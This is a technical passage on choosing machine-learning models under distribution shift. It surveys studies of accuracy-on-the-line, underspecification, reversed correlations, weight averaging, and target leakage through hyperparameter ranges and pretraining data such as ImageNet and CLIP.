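The best evidence for a stable relation comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers, and varied the hyperparameters, random seeds, training time and amount of training data. They tested each model on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

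The points lie closest to a straight line after a *probit transform*, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where models have little room to differ. The R² in this table is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that a straight line accounts for:

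| Training data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | New photographs collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
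| Computer renderings of household objects | Renderings with different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Many of these models are much worse than any a developer would consider, so a developer could still choose the wrong model even when R² is close to 1. Suppose that two thirds of the models have target accuracies between 67% and 95%. The typical deviation from the line near 85% is then about 0.8 points for an R² of 0.997, 1.8 points for 0.984 and 4.8 points for 0.881. A developer could trust the order of close candidates on CIFAR-10.2 but not on the camera traps. Among DomainBed's natural-image datasets, the oracle also gained the most on camera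 traps.

Miller and colleagues also varied hyperparameters, training time and training set size one at a time. On CIFAR-10.2, the resulting models stayed on the same line relating training-distribution accuracy to target accuracy, with an R² of 0.99 in each case, and the pattern was similar for four other shifts. Tuning and early stopping moved models along the line, so a setting that raised accuracy on the training distribution also raised it on the target.

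Pretraining can put candidates on different lines. Networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as the others on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but on a different one on the camera traps. The relation also depended on weight decay there, a penalty on large weights that developers routinely tune. If two candidates lie on different lines, the one with the lower validation score may be better on the target.

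### Why the relation can be so regular

The results are far more regular than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would require. Miller and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simple model. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and inputs with label y follow a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ and predicts the sign of the result. On the training distribution,

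probit(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. In the target domain, the centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(training accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line through zero, and the second is the deviation from that line. The deviation depends on the component of the random shift along the direction the classifier uses. In d dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions, so the deviation nearly disappears.

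When α/γ = 0.7, models with accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% on the training domains have accuracies of 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% on the target domain. Their accuracies drop by different amounts, but their ranking stays the same.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers rely on. In Colored MNIST, the shift reverses the cue that training favours, so the second term is large and differs between candidates. For the result to hold, the inputs must also keep the same pattern of variation, although its overall size can change. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Noise that was independent from pixel to pixel gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images gave 0.93.

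Mania and Sra (2020) suggest a different explanation in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* They show that models' accuracies on two domains fall along a line if each image is about equally likely in both domains and a more accurate model rarely fails on an image that a less accurate one gets right. Colored MNIST breaks both conditions. Images on which colour and shape disagree are more than twice as common in the reversed domain, and on 11.25% of all training images the shape model is right and the colour model is wrong, although the shape model is less accurate overall.

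### Equal validation scores, unequal models

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the relation tighter. Strong data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

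One possible reason target accuracy varies on Camelyon17 is that many of its images come from the same slide and look alike. A large test set therefore contains much less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making test sets from altered copies of a few images, and target accuracy became more variable.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained models that differed only in their random seed and found that these had nearly the same validation accuracy but performed differently on stress tests, such as images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

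When a task is underspecified, models with equal accuracy on the training domains can differ widely on a new one, and training-domain validation cannot rank them. Suppose that 20 candidates tie at 95% on the training domains and that their target accuracies are drawn uniformly between 50% and 95%. Validation then leaves the developer to choose at random, which gives an average target accuracy of 72.5%, while the best of the 20 averages about 93%. The regret is about 20 points, and a larger validation set from the training hospitals would not reduce it. The developer needs other information to separate the candidates, such as labelled images from another hospital.

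### When the better score belongs to the worse model

A tie is not the worst case. The Colored MNIST results show that the order can be reversed when researchers design a dataset for that purpose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the same reversal in data that nobody had designed to produce it. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

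They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This produced 1,000 classifiers trained by ERM. They also used a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for being sensitive to the same features. This produced 24 times as many classifiers, with a much wider range of accuracies.

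In nearly all of the ten networks, more epochs of ERM slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer among the more varied classifiers. As their accuracy on the training hospitals increased, their accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was not the best one for the training hospitals.

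Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods and found inverse correlations between training-domain and target accuracy, to different extents, in four. On waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and on WildTime-arXiv, whose data shift over time, the epochs with the highest training-domain accuracy were not those with the highest target accuracy. This held within a single method and between methods, so training-domain validation would have been a poor way to choose when to stop training and which method to use.

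They explain the reversal with features that predict the label well in the training domains but badly in the target. A small example shows why the size of the shift matters. Let the label be y = x + e, where x is a stable feature and e is random noise with variance 1. A model that predicts y from x alone has a mean squared error of 1 in both domains. A second feature, s, equals y plus noise with variance 0.25 in the training domain. The best combination of the two features in that domain is (x + 4s)/5, which reduces the error to 0.2.

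| Variance of the noise in s | Error using x alone | Error using x and s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (training domain) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 (mild shift) | 1 | 0.68 |
| 9 (severe shift) | 1 | 5.8 |

After the mild shift, the model with both features loses accuracy but is still better than the other, so training-domain validation chooses correctly. After the severe shift, it chooses the same model, which is now much worse than the other. Teney and colleagues likewise expect accuracy on the training domains and on the new domain to be positively correlated under mild shifts and inversely correlated under larger ones. Under an extreme shift, they expect every model to do badly.

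Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the target error under given conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

### Why earlier studies saw no reversal

A large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no case in which higher accuracy on the training distribution came with lower accuracy on the target. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they plotted only their ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the classifiers had similar training-domain accuracies but very different target accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. Teney and colleagues found that higher training-domain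 accuracy came with lower target accuracy only when they compared different numbers of epochs within one network.

Selecting models before plotting them has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose developers tuned every method for training-domain accuracy and then found no correlation between that and accuracy on the target domain. All the methods had reached 98–99% on the training distribution, so their scores there varied too little to reveal a correlation. Researchers who discard every model with a lower validation score can't find out whether some of those models were better on the target.

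This is a sound objection to using such studies as evidence for training-domain validation. It is less useful to a developer without target labels, who would still have to identify the better models among those with lower training-domain accuracy. Deliberately lowering that accuracy would not help, since many models that perform poorly on the training domains also perform poorly on the target domain.

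It is also unclear how often the order reverses among the candidates in an ordinary search. The strongest pattern on Camelyon17 came from classifiers that Teney and colleagues deliberately made different from one another, retraining only the last layer. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. The results for ordinary ERM and for the other datasets are more relevant to developers, because they routinely choose how many epochs to train for.

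### Benchmarks with mild shifts

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question what we can conclude from the positive correlations. They argue that a benchmark can test robustness to misleading cues only if relying on those cues lowers accuracy on its target domain. On a benchmark that meets their conditions for such a test, training-domain and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but most of the popular benchmarks they examined have one.

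If colour matched the label in 78% of target images in a version of Colored MNIST, the colour model would score 78% there and the shape model 75%, so the colour model would be better in both domains. Training-domain validation would have no regret, but the experiment would provide no evidence about a target in which the colours reverse. Ignoring colour would improve target accuracy only if the match fell below 75%.

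The argument therefore limits how far the benchmark evidence applies without contradicting it. Training-domain validation is a good rule if the shifts developers face are as mild as those in the benchmarks. But a developer can't determine from the positive correlations whether the shift to the next hospital will be that mild.

### Reversals hidden in an average

The ranking of two models can also reverse on part of a target domain without reversing overall. Suppose model A beats model B on the training domains and the target contains 1,000 images. On 600 of them, A is right 55% of the time and B 65%. On the other 400, A is right 95% of the time and B 60%. Overall, A scores 71% and B 63%, the same order as on the training domains, although B is more accurate on the group of 600.

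Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets:

1. Train many models on the same training domains. Measure each one's accuracy there and record which target images it classifies correctly.
2. Give every target image a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted images.
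3. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between training-domain accuracy and weighted target accuracy as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the desired size of the subset.
4. Repeat the search for subsets of different sizes.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. For each target, the table shows the largest subset they report that has a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The ordinary correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how well a straight line fits the transformed accuracies.

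| Target | Share of target in the subset | Correlation, whole target | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, whole target | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
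| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | +0.35 |

Only the X-rays have such a subset covering more than half of the target. A smaller subset of 45,000 X-rays (63%) has a correlation of −0.91 and a rank correlation of −0.93.

Rank correlations matter more than ordinary correlations for model selection, and they weaken two of the results. For the sketches and hospital 5, models with higher training-domain accuracy still tend to rank higher on the selected images, so a few models with extreme accuracies probably produce the negative ordinary correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues state that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for these two targets.

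### Would any search find such subsets?

A target with thousands of images has so many subsets that a search for negative correlations will find some by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models as well as the images. They used 60% of the models to search for subsets, 20% to choose between the results and 20% to calculate the final correlations. If a subset's negative correlation depended only on accidental mistakes by the first group of models, it should largely disappear in the last group.

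Several other comparisons make chance an unlikely explanation for the negative correlation in the larger subsets. Random subsets of reasonable size usually kept the positive correlation of the whole target. On the X-rays, the correlation in the selected subsets weakened but stayed negative when the final test used models with a different type of architecture from those used in the search. Selected subsets of different sizes also shared more images than random subsets would have.

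The checks don't establish why the better models fail on these images, but label errors are one possibility. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a more accurate model is more likely to predict the true class and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule out this kind of explanation by testing the images that models misclassify most often. The correlations on those images are usually near zero, but they are between −0.30 and −0.44 for the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, so label errors may contribute to the result.

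A subset's size can also exaggerate how much of the target has a problem. Suppose that, as models improve on the training domains, their accuracy falls from 60% to 20% on 10% of the target images and stays at 90% on another 40%. On these two groups together, which make up half of the target, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%. The correlation is strongly negative, although the better models do worse on only a fifth of the subset. The search can include images on which accuracy doesn't change in order to reach the requested size.

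The X-ray subset differs from the rest of the target in ways that doctors could recognise. In the subset, 68% of X-rays have a record in a category of less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the whole target. The share without any finding is almost the same, at 39% and 38%. For datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues tried using language and vision models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

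OODSelect needs labelled target images and the predictions of hundreds of models, so a developer can't use it to choose a model for an unseen domain. Its results still matter for selection because a hospital's patients may resemble the subset it finds more than the whole target. A model chosen for its average accuracy could then be the wrong one for that hospital, even if the benchmark showed an almost perfect positive correlation.

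### Tuning gains as the shift grows

Most of these studies correlate the accuracies of whole collections of models. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, asked instead whether an improvement found by tuning on the training data carries over to the target. They studied models that predict a range for a quantity, such as the strength of concrete or the output of a power plant, and compared three conditions:

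- *No shift*: the test data are a random sample from the training domain.
- *Soft shift*: the training and target data cover the same range, but in different proportions. On most datasets, a case one standard deviation above the average on the chosen variable, such as temperature, has an 18% chance of being in the training domain, and a case one below has an 82% chance.
- *Hard shift*: on five of the seven datasets, the target lies entirely outside the training range, for example concrete older than any in the training data. The other two have a new type of engine fault and a sensor's first winter.

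They tuned eight methods by random search, using only training-domain data, and repeated everything with five seeds. They measured quality with the Winkler score, which is the width of the predicted range plus a large penalty if the true value falls outside it. For each of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and seed, they compared the tuned model with one using default settings.

| Condition | Rank correlation between the gain in validation and the gain in the test | Tuned model better than default |
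|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Tuning helped about as much under soft shift as without any shift. Under hard shift, it didn't help on average, but it had very large effects in both directions. For one method, changing the kernel (the function that determines how smoothly a model's predictions vary) improved the score by 60% on one dataset and worsened it by 419% on another. The training data contain no information about what happens outside their range, so validating on them can't show which kernel will work there.

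The correlation was only 0.33 without a shift, so tuning gains were hard to predict even under the best conditions. The 280 combinations come from just seven datasets, and the results concern predicted ranges, not classification accuracy. Still, the study measures how much a developer gains from choosing a setting, which a correlation over hundreds of good and bad models doesn't measure.

### Averaging weights along a training run

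Some of the inconsistency among candidate models is random variation between checkpoints, which a developer can reduce by averaging the network's weights over many training steps. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, and it depends less on the exact step at which training stops.

In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) average the weights after every training step within a window. The window begins when the loss on held-out training-domain data stops falling and ends when that loss has clearly started to rise. They argue that the average tends to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and that such a network should lose less accuracy when the domain changes.

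In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that target accuracy could vary erratically even between checkpoints of a single run, which makes early stopping unreliable. A running average of the weights, started near the beginning of training, made target accuracy steadier and improved its rank correlation with validation accuracy on the training domains. They then combined the predictions of several weight-averaged networks from separate runs.

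The methods had these average target accuracies on the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST:

| Method | Mean target accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM in DomainBed | 63.3% |
| ERM in the SWAD experiments | 64.2% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| Running average from one run | 66.5% |
| Ensemble of Averages | 68.0% |

SWAD beat ERM by 2.7 points when the same researchers trained both. This is more than the 1.7 points that DomainBed's ERM gained from oracle selection on these datasets, and it required no target labels. But the difference doesn't measure better selection alone, because averaging also produces networks that were not among the original candidates. The ensemble's further gain requires running several networks for every prediction.

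Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) later extended the idea to separate training runs in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They started the runs from the same weights, used different hyperparameters and averaged the networks into one. A developer can then average many candidates instead of picking the best, but this works only if the runs remain similar enough.

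Averaging checkpoints can reduce random differences between them, but it can't correct an error they all share. If every checkpoint in the window relies on colour, the averaged network will very probably rely on it too, and a steadier validation score will make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

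## Leakage that happens before a model is selected

A researcher who chooses every model by training-domain validation and tests it once on fresh images can still benefit from information about the target domain. That information may have entered earlier, when someone set the hyperparameter ranges, designed the algorithm or pretrained the network. The final test can't detect this, because the fresh images come from the target domain.

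### Search ranges

Narrow search ranges, which Gagnon-Audet and colleagues warned about in oracle experiments, can also leak target information under a target-blind rule. Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed lets researchers narrow the ranges to save computation, and someone could do this after seeing target results.

The effect could be very large on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, where IRM needs a strong penalty to do well. DomainBed draws the penalty on a logarithmic scale, so only about one draw in 20 falls between 50,000 and 100,000. Even then, training-domain validation tends to select a model that relies on colour instead. If a researcher searches only that range, every candidate has a strong penalty, and the chosen model could score far above the usual 10% even though nobody used a target label to choose between the candidates.

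Changing a search range isn't always leakage. Yu and colleagues lowered the range for MMD's penalty tenfold because the training loss would not fall otherwise, a problem any developer could have noticed without target data.

### Algorithms developed on the benchmark

Suppose a researcher develops ten versions of an algorithm, selects every model by training-domain validation, and publishes the version with the highest target accuracy. Rerunning that version with new seeds would remove the selection noise from the published figure. It would not remove any advantage the version has because it suits the benchmark's target domains unusually well, and the researcher needed target results to find that version.

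Zaveri guarded against this by fixing his selection rule before testing it on new datasets. Most algorithms are not tested this way, and since 2020 researchers have been building on whatever scores well in DomainBed.

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), a newer dataset, gives some idea of how much this matters. It contains about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object. All the objects share ten domains, such as grass, water, autumn and dim light, and each object has ten more of its own. Yu and colleagues tested ten algorithms on the six domains that were public. If earlier algorithms beat ERM because of the older datasets, their lead should shrink on this one.

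| Algorithm | Mean lead over ERM on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet | Lead on NICO++, Yu and colleagues | Lead on NICO++, Zhang, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |
| CORAL | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Fishr | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| SagNet | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |

Only SWAD's lead shrinks in both experiments, and its figure for the older datasets is inflated because it was trained three times as long as ERM on DomainNet. These four algorithms therefore show little sign of having been fitted to the older datasets. But they are well known and other researchers kept using them, so they may have held up better than most.

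### What pretraining on ImageNet contributes

Most networks in this field start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the target domain also consists of photographs, pretraining has already exposed the network to many similar images, often with the same labels. This practice continues in 2026. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, for example, starts from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

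Yu and colleagues measured how much the pretrained weights contribute by training ERM with *linear probing*, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only its last layer, and with *fine-tuning*, which trains every layer. Fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains, so it should do better if target accuracy comes mainly from them. They also measured how different each domain looks from ImageNet, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two collections of images.

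| Target domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

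Linear probing wins on the three domains most like ImageNet but loses badly on the three least like it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained weights leak information about the target. An algorithm could therefore score well by preserving those weights, even if little of what it learned from the training domains carried over to the target.

They recommend starting from random weights. For datasets too small for that, such as PACS and VLCS, they recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, linear probing no longer beats fine-tuning on Office-Home, scoring 43.4% against 57.3%.

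That reversal is weak evidence that the leak is gone. Linear probing needs features that already separate the classes, and self-supervised features may not do this. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing scores only 7.5% on Office-Home, while fine-tuning scores 53.8%. Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet removes the labels, which probably matter a great deal, but the network is still trained on over a million photographs, so photographs are not an unseen domain.

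### How the rankings change

Yu and colleagues then compared ten algorithms under the usual protocol and under a new one with self-supervised pretraining. They used a ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 weights and a vision transformer with MoCo-v3 weights. On DomainNet and NICO++ they also tested each model on two target domains at once.

| Algorithm | Rank with supervised ResNet-50 | Rank with MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | Rank with MoCo-v3 transformer |
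|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| IRM | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| MMD | 10 | 5 | 10 |

RSC rises from seventh to second, while Fishr and SagNet fall below ERM. These changes are easy to overrate because, with the transformer, the algorithms from second to seventh place have average accuracies between 71.6% and 72.0%. RSC leads ERM by only 0.2 points with the transformer, but by 2.2 points with the MoCo-v2 network, which is much more convincing.

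The training setup changed along with the pretraining. Most of the supervised results came from DomainBed's own leaderboard, which used 5,000 training steps on DomainNet instead of 15,000 and the old range for MMD's penalty. MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet in those results and 39.3% in the MoCo-v2 ones. That difference alone raises MMD's average by more than 3 points, so its rise to fifth place may have little to do with leakage.

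Yu and colleagues also trained the ten algorithms from random weights on DomainNet and NICO++. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under supervised pretraining, 0.58 with the ranking under MoCo-v2 and 0.60 with the ranking under MoCo-v3. Less leakage from self-supervised pretraining would produce this pattern, but with only ten algorithms the difference could easily be chance. SWAD's first place is the most reliable result, since SWAD also came first without pretraining.

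### Several target domains for each model

DomainBed selects a separate model for each target domain, so a researcher with target information can tune each model to its target. Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on several targets, because one choice of hyperparameters is unlikely to be the best for all of them. A developer whose model will run in many places also has to settle on one choice of hyperparameters.

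They tested this by training on three domains of a dataset and using the other three as targets. An oracle then chose a setting for each target separately, or one setting for two or three targets together. These are the accuracies on three of the targets in NICO++:

| How the setting was chosen | Autumn | Rock | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 78.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 76.7% |
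| Oracle, separately for each target | 79.4% | 79.6% | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| Oracle, one setting for all three | 79.4% | 79.6% | 71.4% | 76.8% |

The setting that was best for autumn and rock did poorly on dim light. The oracle's gain over training-domain validation therefore fell from 0.49 points to 0.10. In the other three groups of targets, it fell from 1.26 to 0.72, from 0.82 to 0.53 and from 0.07 to 0.04. Some reduction is almost inevitable, because one shared setting can never have a higher average than the best setting for each target. The oracle's settings were chosen and scored on the same images, so all these gains also include selection noise.

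The same approach limits leakage through search ranges, because a range tuned to one target may not suit the others. It does not limit leakage from pretraining data that resemble all the targets.

Zhang, He and colleagues report that target information helps little on NICO++. Averaged over the 16 algorithms they compared, their oracle gained 0.2 points on NICO++, 0.5 on DomainNet and Office-Home, 1.6 on PACS and 2.7 on VLCS. They attribute the small gain on NICO++ mainly to its photographs, which show each kind of object consistently across domains and so make training more stable. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across random seeds was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS.

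These results don't separate the effect of the number of domains from the effects of the dataset's other properties. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which did vary the number of targets, the gain for a single target was larger on NICO++ than on DomainNet. The gain also depends on how restricted the oracle is. Zhang, He and colleagues found a gain of 3.6 points for ERM on VLCS, where the gain with DomainBed's restricted oracle was only 0.1 points.

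### Removing a style from the pretraining data

Pretraining on web images repeats the ImageNet problem on a larger scale, because the web contains sketches, paintings and clip art as well as photographs. One form of leakage is *sample contamination*, in which the training data contain the test examples themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports this for language models, some of which reproduced test questions word for word along with the correct answers. *Domain contamination*, in which the training data contain none of the test images but many others in the same style, is harder to remove.

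Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured its effect on CLIP. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well on sketches and other drawings. But about 11 million such *renditions* remained in those data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the whole style:

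1. They started with LAION-200M, about 200 million images with captions from the web, from which near-duplicates had already gone.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine textures, while renditions have flat or simplified ones.
3. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them so strictly that about 98% of the images they accepted were of the right kind.
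4. This produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.
5. They trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the two sets.

CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases that name the possible classes, which researchers call zero-shot classification. With 57 million training images in each case, it achieved these accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

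| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The strict filter also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have helped with renditions, but adding back only renditions restored all the lost accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing style.

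CLIP learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings, since 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing on tests with this many classes. Some of that accuracy may still come from contamination. If 2% of the 57 million natural images were wrongly accepted, more than a million unsuitable images remained.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to make an existing CLIP model forget a dataset, because retraining CLIP for every domain is expensive. The model was trained to give DomainNet images the same kind of features as random noise, while ordinary training continued on other images. Its mean accuracy on DomainNet's six domains fell by about 9 points compared with a model that had only the ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 3.2 points, and the model still classified 53% of DomainNet's clip art correctly. The method is therefore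 a rough substitute for retraining, since it damages some unrelated knowledge and leaves much of the contamination in place.

### Images that the pretrained model already recognised

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the target images instead of the training data. For each image in five DomainBed datasets, they measured alignment, which is how closely CLIP's features for the image matched its features for the correct label before any training on the task. Alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. Having seen a similar image apparently helps little unless the model also learned what the image shows.

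They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those that scored above 0.4, because these often contained the object's written name. They split the rest at 0.21. The table compares ERM and CLIPood with a model trained on labelled images from every domain, including the target. CLIPood keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
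|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. Many of the poorly aligned images are hard for other reasons, such as a small object, and even the model trained on the target domain loses 15.2 points on them. The 12.4-point difference between these drops is a better estimate of how much accuracy CLIPood loses because of poor alignment in pretraining. This estimate still depends on the alignment threshold, which Teterwak and colleagues chose by looking at where accuracy started to rise.

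They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and largely fail to learn new features that generalise. The Terra Incognita results suggest that this is too strong. On the undivided camera-trap images, CLIP scored 33.2% without fine-tuning and CLIPood scored 58.5%, a gain of 25 points from training on images from other cameras. On the other four datasets, the average gain was only about 2 points. CLIPood learned a lot where CLIP was weak, but it still scored far below the 92.4% of the model trained on the target.

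Even this study does not rule out the first kind of leakage. Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's developers recommend, and some of those developers may have chosen them after seeing results on the same datasets.

### How well a system works and whether a method generalises

The obvious objection is that developers use pretrained models. Vision transformers pretrained with CLIP are among the most widely used starting points for image tasks, according to *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025). A company that sorts clip art from the web gains nothing from knowing how a network would do if it had never seen clip art. Teterwak and colleagues defend their use of CLIP as the more realistic setting, and Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants high target accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights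 available.

The reply is right that a system should be tested with the pretraining it will actually have. But the result applies to a new domain only if pretraining covered that domain about as well as it covered the benchmark. This is plausible for clip art but doubtful for scans from a particular hospital, which are unlikely to be on the web. For a style missing from the pretraining data, the 17.8% in the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is a better guide than the 39.6%.

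A high score alone can't show whether a *method* generalises from its training domains. CLIPood averages 78.1% on the five undivided datasets, but CLIP already scores 71.5% without training on them. The 78.1% would matter to a buyer, but the 6.6-point difference is a better starting point for a researcher who wants to know what CLIPood adds. Most of that difference comes from camera-trap images. Fine-tuning with ERM gives 65.5%, which is lower than CLIP's score without fine-tuning.

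Excluding pretraining altogether also has a drawback, because a method may work by making good use of pretrained features, and a test from random weights would not show that benefit. Yu and colleagues' self-supervised protocol is a compromise between supervised pretraining and no pretraining.

Papers could at least state what data the network had already been trained on. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) declares that it used no target data for training, validation, hyperparameter tuning or model selection, but this list omits pretraining. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of wireless channels, accompanies every result with a statement of the data used in development, including any overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark's maps and sites. This lets a developer judge whether a model had an advantage on the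 benchmark that it won't have in the new domain, though it doesn't remove the leak.
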